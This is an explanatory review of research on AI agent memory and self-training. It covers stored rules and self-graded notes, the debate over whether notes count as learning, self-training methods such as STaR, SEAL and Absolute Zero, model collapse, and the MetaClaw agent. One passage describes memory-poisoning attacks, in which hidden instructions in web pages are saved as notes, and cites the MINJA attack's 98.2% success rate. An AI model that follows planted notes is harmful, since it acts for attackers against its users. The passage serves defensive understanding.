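| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

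For Llama 4 Scout, the weaker model, keeping the advice wiped out almost the entire benefit of memory. Qwen3-Coder-Next lost only a few points.

These results are good evidence that stored rules can do harm, but they do not establish that errors return in the way Wang and colleagues propose. To test that, the researchers traced each new rule's ancestors, meaning the old rules that were in the context when the agent produced the records the new rule was based on. They flagged a rule as bad if the agent scored at least 5 points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most of the six settings they examined, new rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged, by up to 55 percentage points. However, a rule that the agent retrieves mainly for hard tasks will look bad even if it is sound, and so will its descendants. Wang and colleagues describe the finding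 as an association and say they did not recheck the totals.

Cleaning up the rules had mixed results. AutoRefine, which regularly deletes the rules with the worst records, beat plain rule storage in only one of six settings and did worse in four, although it also differed in other ways. Having the stronger model GPT-5.5 screen each new rule raised the success rate of rule storage on WebShop from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when Wang and colleagues added the screened rules to Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. At least in this test, even screened rules were worse than advice written for the task at hand.

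A result from Ye and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On SCUBA, they also tested Synapse, an older method that shows the agent records of earlier attempts as examples. It scored 33.2%, higher than both ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory.

### Notes that overrate wrong answers

Outside a benchmark, there is often no answer key, so a language model has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. Models tend to grade their own wrong answers too highly, as they did on the factual questions. In a memory system, the harness then stores the wrong answer with a good grade, and the agent later uses it as an example to follow.

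Asadolahi and colleagues measured the effect on BIRD, a set of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing database queries. For each question, the agent saw the four most similar earlier cases with their grades. It then wrote a query and graded it without seeing the correct query. It accepted 90% of its correct queries, but also 76% of its incorrect ones.

At these rates, a store quickly fills up with errors. The agent answered 54% of questions correctly, so 100 questions would produce 54 right queries and 46 wrong ones. It would approve about 49 of the right queries (54 × 0.90) and 35 of the wrong ones (46 × 0.76). About 42% of the approved queries would therefore be wrong, which matches the share Asadolahi and colleagues found in the store.

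The agent also made more errors when more of the cases it retrieved were wrong. Going from none wrong to all wrong was associated with an error rate about 38 percentage points higher. Part of this may be because hard questions resemble other hard questions, which the agent also tends to get wrong, but the pattern persisted among questions of similar difficulty.

Even so, the agent did slightly better with self-graded memory (54.0%) than without memory (52.4%). A store can apparently still be useful when two out of five of its approved cases are wrong, perhaps because even a wrong query can show how the database is organised.

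An obvious remedy is to have a stronger model check the grades. Asadolahi and colleagues show mathematically why this may fail. Let *U* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the stored grade is *r* and a second judge's grade is *V*, their errors are

*b* = *r* − *U* and *ν* = *V* − *U*

Some of the second judge's error may repeat the first, so they write *ν* = *βb* + *η*, where *η* is the part unrelated to *b*. Now suppose the harness moves the stored grade a fraction *α* of the way towards the second judge's grade. The remaining error is

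(1 − *α*(1 − *β*)) · *b* + *α* · *η*

If *β* = 0, the judges' errors are unrelated, and moving the grade halfway removes half the original error but adds some noise. If *β* = 1, the first term is *b*, so all of the original error remains no matter how far the harness moves the grade.

GPT-5.4 was somewhat better than Haiku at grading Haiku's factual answers, but the two tended to make the same mistakes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.31, and averaging the grades of three GPT-5.4 models of different sizes did not reduce it (0.33). The errors of the checker that looked up evidence had a correlation of only 0.05 with Haiku's. Corrections from GPT-5.4 raised the correlation between the stored grades and the truth from 0.22 to 0.32, while corrections from the evidence checker raised it to 0.81.

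For the database agent, Asadolahi and colleagues built a low-compute check that needs no answer key. It flags a query that crashes, times out or gives different results when run twice. It also flags a query that returns nothing when the question should have an answer, or that searches for a name that isn't in the question, which suggests the agent copied the name from an old case. About 90% of the flagged queries were wrong. The harness lowered their grades but left the cases in the store, and accuracy rose to 56.9%, averaged over only two runs (55.7% and 58.1%).

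However, better grading is unlikely to solve the whole problem. Ye and colleagues used the benchmark's grading instead of a language model's, and memory still lowered scores on WebArena when the tasks came in random orders.

### Lessons applied too widely

A note can also give bad advice even when it comes from a real success. When WebArena's map site failed to load in Ye and colleagues' experiments, the agent estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere and ignores roads. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the agent saved the method as a lesson. It later retrieved the lesson in other map tasks, including questions about travel time that it should have answered with the site's route planner. The earlier in a run the lesson appeared, the more often the agent used it.

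Tang and colleagues checked for this kind of error by testing lessons on four groups of tasks: the original task and close variants, other tasks where the lesson should help, tasks that look similar but call for a different approach, and tasks the agent could already do. Many lessons helped on the tasks where they were supposed to help but hurt performance on others. Broad lessons with no stated conditions did the most harm, and they often kept their benefit when they were narrowed afterwards.

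Their remedy is to treat each lesson as a hypothesis and test it before storing it. A lesson has to specify when it applies, what the agent should do, what should happen as a result, and which program can check this. For example, if a user wants a round-trip flight and gives both dates, the agent should select "round trip" and fill in both dates before searching. The harness then runs test tasks with and without the lesson. For a lesson *h* and a task *x*, the effect is

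Δ(*x*) = score on *x* with *h* − score on *x* without *h*

With the default settings, the harness stores the lesson only if it meets three conditions:

- On 8 tasks where the lesson should help, the average score rises by at least 3 percentage points.
- On 16 tasks chosen to make it fail, it does harm or misses its expected result at most 5% of the time.
- On 16 tasks that the agent could already solve, the average loss is at most 1 percentage point.

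If a lesson helps but fails in a recognisable group of cases, the model gets one chance to narrow the conditions for using it. Otherwise the harness discards the lesson.

In one run, 104 of 380 proposed lessons passed. Another 101 met the first condition but were rejected. These 101 failed 22.8% of the tests designed to expose risky lessons, while the lessons that passed failed 1.3%. A system that kept every lesson that seemed to help would therefore have stored almost as many risky lessons as sound ones.

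Tang and colleagues report higher scores than many rival methods, but several of the rivals used different models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the method itself. Their best WebArena score, 39.8% with DeepSeek-V3.1, is also well below the 54.8% that GPT-5-mini reached without any memory in the Salesforce tests. Their experiments with one part of the system removed are more informative. When they removed the tests designed to make lessons fail, the share of stored lessons that later caused errors or safety violations rose from 3.6% to 10.6%, and the WebArena score fell to 37.4%.

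The procedure takes a lot of computation, since a single lesson can require 40 test tasks, each run at least twice. It also needs a program that can check the results. When Tang and colleagues had a language model judge the tests instead, 9.4% of the stored lessons were harmful, and the WebArena score dropped to 36.7%.

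## Whether stored notes count as learning

An agent with good notes can do better next month than this month with the same weights. Some researchers call this learning, while others say the agent has only written things down. They disagree partly about the word "learning" and partly about the factual question of whether a frozen model with notes can handle combinations of things it has never seen together.

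### Definitions that include notes

*Why Should Machines Learn?* (Simon, 1983) defines learning as any adaptive change in a system that enables it to do the same task, or a similar one, more efficiently and effectively the next time. Most machine-learning researchers of the time accepted this definition. Under this definition, the change can be anywhere in the system, so a stored note counts as learning if it improves later performance.

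By the same standard, storing a note that makes performance worse is not learning. In the Salesforce tests on WebArena, the agent with ReasoningBank wrote and stored notes the same way in every task order, but its score rose only in the default order. Under Simon's definition, it learned only in that order, if at all.

Scott (1983) objected in *Learning* that the definition was both too wide and too narrow. A man who puts a new blade in his razor will shave better, but nobody would say he has learned anything. The same is largely true of a vendor that replaces a model with a stronger one. Conversely, a reader who finds out that Scott was born on a Tuesday has learned something, even though it is hard to imagine a task that it would help with.

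Scott proposed that a system learns when it builds a representation of its past interactions with its environment that the system itself can retrieve and interpret. An agent's notes about its earlier attempts fit this description well, whether or not they are useful.

Ren and colleagues also count stored notes as learning, and they treat saving a useful lesson as self-improvement in the same sense as retraining the model. They describe a skill as a reusable change that an agent makes to itself and keeps, whether as a tool, an instruction, a memory entry or a change in the weights. In their view, these forms differ only in where the skill is stored.

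*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) also argues that continual learning does not strictly require changes to the weights, but it criticises systems that merely put old text back into the context. It proposes judging memory by whether the agent's later actions improve. Under this test, which is close to Simon's definition, whether stored notes count as learning depends on experimental results rather than on where the information is stored.

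### Gaining knowledge and using it faster

A system can perform better without knowing anything new. Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, distinguished this kind of improvement from gaining knowledge. He started from Allen Newell's proposal to describe a program by its goals and knowledge while ignoring how it works inside. In such a description, a system that knows certain facts also knows all their logical consequences, however long they would take to work out.

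LEX, for example, was a program for solving integrals. It started with the standard rules of integration and searched through the possible ways of applying them, so with unlimited time it could already solve every problem the rules could solve. With practice, it found out which rules to try on which problems, which made it much faster but added no knowledge in Newell's sense. Dietterich called this kind of improvement *symbol-level learning*.

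MRS was a database that could draw logical conclusions. Given the rule that all men are mortal, it could not determine whether Homer was mortal, because it had no record that Homer was a man. Once a user entered that fact, it answered correctly. Dietterich classed this as *knowledge-level learning*, though he noted that people did not usually think of such databases as learning systems.

Other programs inferred general rules from examples. AQ11 used 290 cases of diseased soybean plants to produce rules for diagnosing 15 diseases. The rules did not follow logically from the cases, so they went beyond what AQ11 had been given. Dietterich counted this as knowledge-level learning too, but of a kind that logic alone could not explain.

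Today's agents do all of these things. A coding assistant that gets a new manual is like MRS. If it stores a solution it could have worked out again, the note only saves time, as in LEX. A note that states a general lesson from a few attempts is more like a rule from AQ11, and it can be wrong for the same reason. Changing the weights through training can likewise add facts or just make a model faster or more reliable at something it could already do.

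The classification also depends on whether one considers the whole system or only part of it. LEX as a whole gained no knowledge, but the part that stored advice about the rules did. Dietterich found the same difficulty with chess, where anyone who knows the rules already knows perfect play in Newell's sense, so a grandmaster's years of study would add no knowledge. Dietterich avoided this conclusion by separating the grandmaster's knowledge of the rules from a growing collection of remembered positions.

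When an agent stores facts about a website, the model and its stored notes together gain knowledge, but the model alone does not. People who disagree about whether the agent has learned may have different systems in mind.

### The case for calling notes a memo

Xu and colleagues are writing about the model. They argue that an agent remains a novice however many notes it stores, because expertise consists of general rules that can be applied to new cases. A store supplies old cases that resemble the new one, and the frozen model has to work out the new case from them with the abilities it had at release.

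Xu and colleagues support this with a theory from neuroscience that the brain has two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus quickly records individual experiences, and the neocortex slowly extracts what they have in common, partly during sleep. They say that current agents have only the fast system. They want developers to keep notes and add a second step that regularly trains the model on selected experiences.

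The theory does not easily support a strict distinction between memory and learning, since it describes both systems as learning. Xu and colleagues call agent memory "the fast-learning half" at one point. Their more important claim is that notes alone cannot provide a certain kind of generalisation, and they offer a theorem to support it.

### The theorem about unseen combinations

Suppose a field has *k* basic concepts, such as 50 drugs, and some rule determines what happens when two of them are combined. The number of pairs is

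*N* = *k*(*k* − 1)/2

For 50 drugs, this is 1,225. A memory system has stored the correct outcome for *n* of these pairs. When a question is about a stored pair, the system looks up the answer and is always right. For any other pair, the frozen model reads the most relevant stored examples and reasons about them. Xu and colleagues assume that it gets at most a share *a* of these unseen pairs right. The system's overall accuracy is then at most

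*n*/*N* + (1 − *n*/*N*) · *a*

If the system may be wrong in at most a share *d* of cases, this has to be at least 1 − *d*. Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ *N* · (1 − *d* − *a*)/(1 − *a*)

If the target accuracy is 90% (*d* = 0.1) and the model gets 60% of unseen pairs right, the fraction is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so the system must store at least 919 of the 1,225 pairs. With 100 drugs, it must store at least 3,713 of 4,950 pairs. Doubling the number of concepts roughly quadruples the number of examples.

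The result depends heavily on *a*. For 50 concepts and a target of 90%:

| Share of unseen pairs the frozen model gets right | Pairs the system must store |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1,050 |
| 60% | 919 |
| 80% | 613 |
| 85% | 409 |
| 90% or more | None |

A system that trains on the examples may need far fewer, because it can learn the rule and apply it to all pairs. Here Xu and colleagues use a standard result from learning theory. Let *c* measure how varied the set of possible rules is, and let *β* be the acceptable probability that the learner misses the target. If the true rule is in the set, a suitable learner needs no more than

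*C* · (*c* · ln(1/*d*) + ln(1/*β*))/*d*

examples, where *C* is a constant. The number of concepts does not appear in the formula. As long as *c* stays the same, the learner can therefore cope with any number of concepts using the same number of examples, while the memory system needs more and more.

The theorem describes what happens as the number of concepts grows, but it does not establish which system needs fewer examples for 50 drugs, because it does not give the value of *C*. With *c* = 1, *d* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.05, the formula gives about 53 · *C*. If *C* were 1, 53 examples would be enough. If it were 20, the bound would be 1,060, which is more than the 919 the memory system needs. For more complicated rules, *c* may grow with the number of concepts. With *c* = 50, the bound is about 1,181 · *C*, so even *C* = 1 would leave the learner with no guaranteed advantage at this size.

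The theorem also assumes an idealised learner. Training a language model on examples doesn't always make it learn the rule behind them, as Gemini's trouble with reversed facts showed. Using the theorem to make predictions about real agents would require evidence that their training methods come close to this ideal.

### When the model can work out the rule

If the frozen model can infer the rule from its context, *a* may reach the target, so the theorem gives no lower bound. Xu and colleagues reply that in-context learning only activates rules that the model acquired in training. They argue that it has no rule to activate if a field's way of combining concepts was absent from the training data.

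The evidence is mixed. Lampinen and colleagues' invented procedure showed success with new combinations, although it resembled taking a derivative, which the model already knew how to do. The small models in Asawa and colleagues' discount test mostly failed. *a* seems to depend on the model and the task, and a later, stronger model may have a higher *a* with the same notes.

In Xu and colleagues' example, the concepts are numbers, and the outcome for two numbers is the remainder when their product plus a secret number is divided by a large prime. With 101 as the prime, to keep the arithmetic simple, if 7 and 12 give 90, the secret number must be 6, because 7 × 12 = 84. The outcome for 9 and 13 is then the remainder when 117 + 6 = 123 is divided by 101, which is 22. A learner that knows the form of the rule needs only one example to find the secret number.

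Xu and colleagues expect a frozen language model to do badly here because such models are poor at this kind of arithmetic with large primes. But the researchers give the learner the form of the rule in advance. A frozen model with the same information and a tool for running code could also calculate the secret number from one example, save it in a note and answer every later question correctly. The performance gap in this example comes from what the two systems are allowed to know and use, not from storing the answer outside the weights.

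The revised paper incorporates much of this objection. According to the abstract of April 2026, agents with notes face a ceiling on new combinations "that no increase in context size or retrieval quality can overcome". The revised appendix instead makes the result conditional on the measured value of *a*. It states that better prompts and retrieval can raise *a*, and that the theorem gives no lower bound for memory once *a* reaches the target. It also states, for a related example, that supplying the rule in the context can remove the gap.

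The appendix also corrects an argument that *a* must always stay well below 1. The argument relied on the fact that a few examples often cannot identify the exact rule. But two rules may differ on only a handful of pairs, so a model that picks the wrong one can still be right almost all the time. A firm limit does exist if the outcomes are completely random and unrelated, but then training would not help with unseen pairs either.

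Whether notes or training work better for new combinations in practice therefore still has to be tested. In a fair test, one copy of a frontier model would store its experiences, and another would train on the same experiences with an equal computing budget. Xu and colleagues have not yet run this comparison.

### In-context learning as temporary training

Another objection is that reading examples may have the same effect as training on them. Two 2023 studies discussed by Xu and colleagues, one by Akyürek and colleagues and the other by Dai and colleagues, found that a simplified language model can carry out a form of gradient descent while it reads. Gradient descent is the usual training method, which changes the weights a little at each step to reduce the error.

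A very small case shows how this works. A model has a single weight *w* and predicts *w* · *x*. The weight starts at 0, and the model gets two examples: *x* = 1 should give 2, and *x* = 2 should give 4. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 changes the weight to

*w* = 0.2 · (2 · 1 + 4 · 2) = 2

For a new input of 3, the model now predicts 6. But one can also get this prediction without changing the weight at all, by comparing the new input with each example and adding up their outputs in proportion:

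0.2 · (2 · (1 · 3) + 4 · (2 · 3)) = 6

The second calculation has the form of *linear attention*, a simplified version of the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different parts of their context. A model with this mechanism can therefore behave as if it had taken a training step on the examples, without changing its stored weights. Ren and colleagues connect this to Schmidhuber's 1991 work, in which one network set temporary "fast weights" in another.

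One reply from Xu and colleagues is that the exact equivalence does not hold in modern models, which have many layers and use a more complicated form of attention. This is a good reason not to treat the small example as a full explanation of in-context learning.

The other reply is that the effect disappears when the session ends. That is true of the model, but a harness can load the same notes at the start of every session and reproduce the effect. For a user of the whole system, the improvement lasts as long as the notes exist and the harness keeps retrieving them.

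### Learned retrieval

Xu and colleagues discuss two systems, MemRL and Memento, that also learn how to choose which stored cases to show the model, and that keep improving without changes to the model's weights. Such systems make it harder to distinguish storing notes from learning, because if a system gets better at choosing, experience has changed its method of choosing as well as the contents of its store.

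*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes two loops. In the inner loop, the agent adds and revises its notes. In the outer loop, the results of its tasks change the rules for writing, finding and deleting notes. An agent could therefore improve by learning to search its notes more effectively, even if the model and the notes stayed the same.

Xu and colleagues answer that the frozen model must still interpret whatever the retriever finds. They think the gains probably come from finding relevant cases more reliably, not from handling new combinations better. That is plausible, but the theorem does not settle it, because choosing better examples may also raise *a*. Testing the agent on combinations missing from its store would give a more direct answer.

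A related objection is that raw records, skills and rules are points on a single scale, with rules the most compressed form of experience. Xu and colleagues accept the scale but argue that the most compressed forms belong in the model's weights. Their example is Voyager, which relies on the model to combine its saved Minecraft programs. Ren and colleagues would count the saved programs themselves as improvements. Both descriptions fit Voyager, and the two groups differ mainly in whether they credit the model or the whole agent.

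### Practical differences between notes and weights

Someone who runs an AI system may care less about whether stored notes are called learning than about what happens when the system picks up something false. For example, a shop's support assistant might conclude from one unusual case that customers can always return opened software.

If the assistant saved the mistake as a note, staff can see which case it came from and delete it, although records the note influenced may remain. If the shop trained the model on the case, the mistake is spread over many weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes tracing, expiring and deleting individual items as much harder in weights than in an external store.

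Xu and colleagues take almost the opposite view of large stores. They argue that a vendor can save each version of the weights and go back to an earlier one, while finding every bad entry in a huge and growing store is impractical. The two views are compatible, because removing one known error is easier with a store, but undoing every change since a given date may be easier with saved weights. Vendors could also undo recent changes to a store if they saved dated copies of it.

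Stores are also easier to attack. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or a message, and an agent that saves them may follow them in later sessions. Xu and colleagues cite an attack called MINJA that planted malicious notes with a success rate of 98.2%, using nothing but ordinary queries. If each contact with outside material has a probability *p* of planting such a note, the chance of at least one success in *m* independent contacts is

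1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

With *p* = 0.001 and 1,000 contacts, this is about 63%, assuming nobody removes the note in the meantime. Changing the weights directly requires much more access, but if a developer later trains the model on the store, the attack can get into the weights too. Xu and colleagues therefore want developers to record where each training example came from and to block an update if test scores fall.

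The mistake about opened software would affect only the assistants that read a particular collection of notes if it were saved there, but a change to a model that many companies share could spread it to all of their customers. The difference is smaller if the vendor puts the change in an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that it can attach for one company and leave off for others. It is also smaller when many agents share a collection of notes, because notes then spread quickly.

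Both kinds of change can also damage things that worked before. Training on new material can make a model forget older skills, and even successfully correcting one fact can weaken unrelated abilities. Adding notes leaves the model's skills intact, but a useful old note may drop so far down the search results that the agent never sees it again. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this "functional forgetting".

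A new version of the weights therefore needs broad tests, including tests of abilities that the training was not supposed to affect. With notes, the cause of a problem is easier to find, because a tester can run the same model with and without the store. But there may be far more systems to test, because a vendor whose agents keep separate notes for each customer may soon have a different system for each one, while retraining produces one new model.

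## Training a model on its own outputs

A lesson that an agent saves as a note has no effect until the harness loads it again. Developers can instead train the lesson into the model's weights through *self-training*, which means changing the weights with data that the model itself produced or selected. People don't have to write the training data, and any gain can remain after every note is deleted.

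### The basic loop

Most methods repeat the same five steps:

1. *Generate.* The model writes several answers to each of many questions.
2. *Check.* An answer key, a test program, a person or the model itself decides which answers are good.
3. *Filter.* The developers keep the good answers and discard the rest.
4. *Train.* Training changes the weights so that the kept answers become more probable.
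5. *Repeat.* The changed model generates the next batch.

If *W*ₜ stands for the weights in round *t*, then

answers ~ P(answer | question; *W*ₜ)

*W*ₜ₊₁ = train(*W*ₜ, answers that pass the check)

Zelikman and colleagues introduced an early version for language models, STaR, in 2022. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and the researchers kept the reasoning if the final answer matched the answer key. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the correct answer and had it write reasoning that led there. They then trained the model on the collected reasoning and repeated the process. Because they checked only the final answer, faulty reasoning that reached the right answer could also get into the training data.

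### Where the new information comes from

It isn't obvious why a model should get better by studying its own answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, relate the puzzle to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, which implies that processing data cannot add information about the world. Let *F* be a fact about the world, *W* the old weights and *W*′ the weights after training on the model's own unfiltered answers. Only *W* and some random choices go into *W*′, so

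I(*F*; *W*′) ≤ I(*F*; *W*)

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another.

Suppose a software library renamed a function in March, and a coding assistant's training ended in January. The model can guess a thousand new names and train on all its guesses without getting closer to the right one. But if a harness runs the code with each guess and keeps the one that works, the results provide information that the model's weights lacked.

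A pass or fail can add only a little information at a time. If *q* is the chance that an answer passes, given everything the model already knows, the result adds at most

−*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*) bits

A pass/fail check on a model's answer gives an average of 1 bit of information when *q*, the chance that the answer passes, is 50%, about 0.08 bits when *q* is 1%, and none when the answer is certain to pass or certain to fail. The model therefore learns the most per attempt from problems of medium difficulty.

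The need for an outside judge is an old problem. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that changed its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

Some methods use no outside judge. Huang and colleagues explain the success of these methods by "hidden knowledge", which the model has but cannot easily use. A language model builds an answer piece by piece, and finding its most probable complete answer can take an enormous search, but calculating the probability of an existing answer is easy. The model can therefore write many answers, pick the one to which it assigns the highest probability, and train on it. Afterwards it gives that answer more often on the first attempt.

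This is the "sharpening" mentioned in the first section. In one version that Huang and colleagues analyse, training aims at

new probability of an answer ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/*β*)

where a smaller *β* means stronger sharpening. With *β* = 1, training squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. After squaring, the right answer has 0.16/(0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73%. But if the answer at 40% is wrong, the same procedure raises the error to 73%.

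Sharpening thus helps only if a model's most probable answers tend to be right. Huang and colleagues found that when the small model Phi-3.5-Mini answered mathematics problems, its correct answers had noticeably higher probabilities than its incorrect ones. Across several tasks and models, picking the most probable of up to 50 answers often worked better than the usual shortcut of choosing the most probable next piece of text at every step. Training on answers picked this way also helped in the cases they tried. The next section discusses whether a sharpened model has gained a new ability.

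### The gap between producing and checking answers

How much a model can gain without outside help depends on how well it judges its own work. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this with the *generation-verification gap*, which is the accuracy of the answers the model keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers. In the simplest case, let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that the model accepts, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

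gap = *pa*/(*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*) − *p*

The gap is positive only if the model accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. For the database agent that Asadolahi and colleagues studied, about 58% of accepted queries were right, compared with 54% of all queries, a gap of only 4 points.

Song and colleagues had models of many sizes write 128 answers to each question and grade their own answers. On school mathematics, using these grades to select answers mostly gave the smallest models no gain in accuracy or made it worse, although they solved some of the problems. Among larger models, the gain as a share of the possible improvement grew with the computation used in training, at least for some ways of checking. Larger models were also better at checking smaller models' answers, and errors by larger models were harder to detect.

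Another test used sudoku on a 4-by-4 grid. The smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing from filtering their own answers, apparently because they couldn't reliably check a finished grid, even though checking one is easier than filling one in. The largest, with 72 billion weights, solved 8.8% of the puzzles, but about 26% of the answers it kept were correct.

On trivia questions, all the gaps were below 1 point, even for the largest Qwen2 model, which answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model cannot recognise a fact it never learned.

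In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that this is too simple for facts a model has half learned. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. The models could consistently recognise a fact before they could recall it, but more training usually closed the gap.

Something similar happens in much larger models. GPT-5.4 was right about half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If it could check its own answers equally well, about 87% of those it kept would be right, which is 37 percentage points higher than without checking.

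That figure is probably too optimistic, because the researchers supplied the incorrect scores. A model already finds its own wrong answers plausible, so it may accept more of them. Davidson and colleagues did not test self-training. Their results suggest that it might make half-learned facts easier to recall, but it still could not supply facts the model lacks.

### A model that writes its own training material

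In the basic loop, a model trains on answers. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model write study material instead, and rewarded it according to what the material did to its weights. Their method, SEAL, works as follows for a passage of text:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it, which the researchers call a *self-edit*.
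2. A copy of the model trains on this material, which changes its weights from *W* to *W*′.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its score becomes the reward.
4. After trying five self-edits for each passage, the researchers keep the best one and train the original model to write more like it.

They used Qwen2.5-7B and ran two rounds with 50 passages each. They then tested the model on new passages, either one at a time or with 200 passages in a single training run:

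| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and statements from the model before SEAL training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and statements from the model after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, so most of the improvement came from the restatements. The information came from people, who had written the passages and the questions that determined the reward. SEAL trained the model to store that information in its weights more effectively.

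A simpler change had a larger effect. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the original model to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing what followed from it, the score was 49.4% without any SEAL training. Two rounds of SEAL training with that instruction raised it to 55.6%. Across five instructions, the training added between 2.5 and 11.4 points, so it seems to help, but the headline comparison used an instruction that left a lot of room for improvement.

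The second test used ARC, a set of visual puzzles. A small Llama model chose how to vary the example puzzles and which training settings to use. Its choices led to a correct solution in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before SEAL training. But the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with good settings. With settings chosen by people, the model solved all eight.

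The method also takes a lot of computing power, because every reward requires a separate training run. One round on the text passages took 750 such runs and about six hours on two high-end graphics processors.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) continues this work with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. It defines a self-edit more broadly, as any procedure a system can run to change itself, including code that alters the harness. In practice, it still limits self-edits to training data and training settings, as SEAL does.

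### A model that sets its own problems

SEAL needs passages and questions from people. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues tried to do without both in Absolute Zero, a method in which one model invents programming problems and solves them. As the proposer, the model might write a short program and an input. A Python interpreter runs the program and records the output. As the solver, the model has to predict the output, find a suitable input, or reconstruct the program from examples. The interpreter checks the answer.

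The proposer needs a reason to write useful problems, since a model that earned rewards only for correct solutions could set itself trivial ones. If *s* is the solver's average success rate on a problem, the proposer's reward is

1 − *s* if *s* is above 0, and 0 if *s* = 0

Problems that the solver always or never solves earn nothing, and the reward is highest for problems that it solves only rarely.

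Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on coding tests rose from 56.6% to 61.6%. Its average on mathematics tests, which had played no part in the training, rose from 23.9% to 39.1%. These gains required no human-written problems beyond a trivial starting example, although the model had learned to program from human code in its original training.

The model learns from the interpreter's output how programs behave, which in principle follows from the rules of Python. In Dietterich's terms, much of this training may resemble LEX's practice with integrals, which made LEX better at using rules it already had. However long it continued, this training would not teach the model unrelated facts, such as who won last month's election.

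### Plateaus, collapse and forgetting

Repeatedly training a model on its own outputs doesn't keep producing gains. Song and colleagues had Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion weights grade their own mathematics answers and train on the ones they kept. Within two or three rounds, the kept answers were almost no more accurate than the models' answers overall. Larger models reached this point about as quickly as smaller ones. In the two smallest models, part of the first round's improvement came from putting answers in the required format rather than solving more problems.

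The answers also became less varied. The 7-billion-weight model became more likely to solve a problem in one or a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues think the model may fail to recognise rare correct answers, and so discard them and settle on common wrong ones.

Without any check, rare answers can disappear by chance. Suppose a model gives some answer 1% of the time, and the next version trains on 100 samples. The probability that this answer is missing from the samples is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model that reproduced its training data exactly would then never give that answer again. In this simple model, the chance that two random answers differ shrinks on average by a factor of

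1 − 1/*n*

in each round, where *n* is the number of samples. With 100 samples it halves in about 69 rounds. Larger samples slow the loss, but real models also make errors in fitting their data, and later versions can inherit them.

Shumailov and colleagues popularized the term *model collapse* for this kind of degradation. In 2024 they demonstrated it by training each version of a small language model on text from the previous version. The same year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that adding each round's output to the original data, instead of replacing that data, could prevent collapse. A reliable check can also help, according to work cited by Song and colleagues. Collapse is therefore a risk when this training is repeated carelessly, which is partly why the five-step loop includes a check.

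Training on new material can also damage what a model learned earlier. Zweiger and colleagues had a model process eight passages in a row and update its weights after each one. Its scores on earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse completely. SEAL had no mechanism to prevent this.

Davidson and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained their models further on unrelated facts. The models soon lost much of their ability to recall the invented facts, but remained better at recognising them. A multiple-choice test could therefore miss much of the forgetting that users would notice.

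After training on a correction to a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked, but many also still confirmed the old one. Training on a new statement may therefore leave the old one in place, unlike replacing a document.

### One agent with both kinds of change

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen et al., 2026) combines stored rules and weight updates in a single agent. When the agent fails a task, a language model reads the record and writes a rule, such as to back up a file before changing it. The harness can use the rule immediately, while the weights are updated later, once the system has collected enough attempts and the user is away. The system treats the user as away during scheduled sleeping hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or during a meeting in the user's Google Calendar.

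Attempts from before a rule change don't enter the training data. Otherwise, training would penalise the model for mistakes that the new rule already prevents.

The researchers simulated 44 working days of office tasks with files and multiple-choice questions. The first 30 days had complicated file tasks. The last 14 mainly tested whether the agent followed conventions it could learn only from feedback, such as a particular date format. "Files completed" is the share of file tasks that passed every automatic check.

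| Model and condition | Part 1: accuracy | Part 1: files completed | Part 2: accuracy | Part 2: files completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5, no adaptation | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5, rules | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, rules and weight updates | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2, no adaptation | 41.1% | 14.7% | 44.9% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2, rules | 44.0% | 17.1% | 49.1% | 67.5% |

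For Kimi-K2.5, the rules added 6.9 points of accuracy in the first part and 5.8 in the second. Weight updates added another 12.3 and 12.7 points. The rules did not raise its completion rate on the complicated files, but they nearly doubled the rate in the second part, where knowing the convention was often enough.

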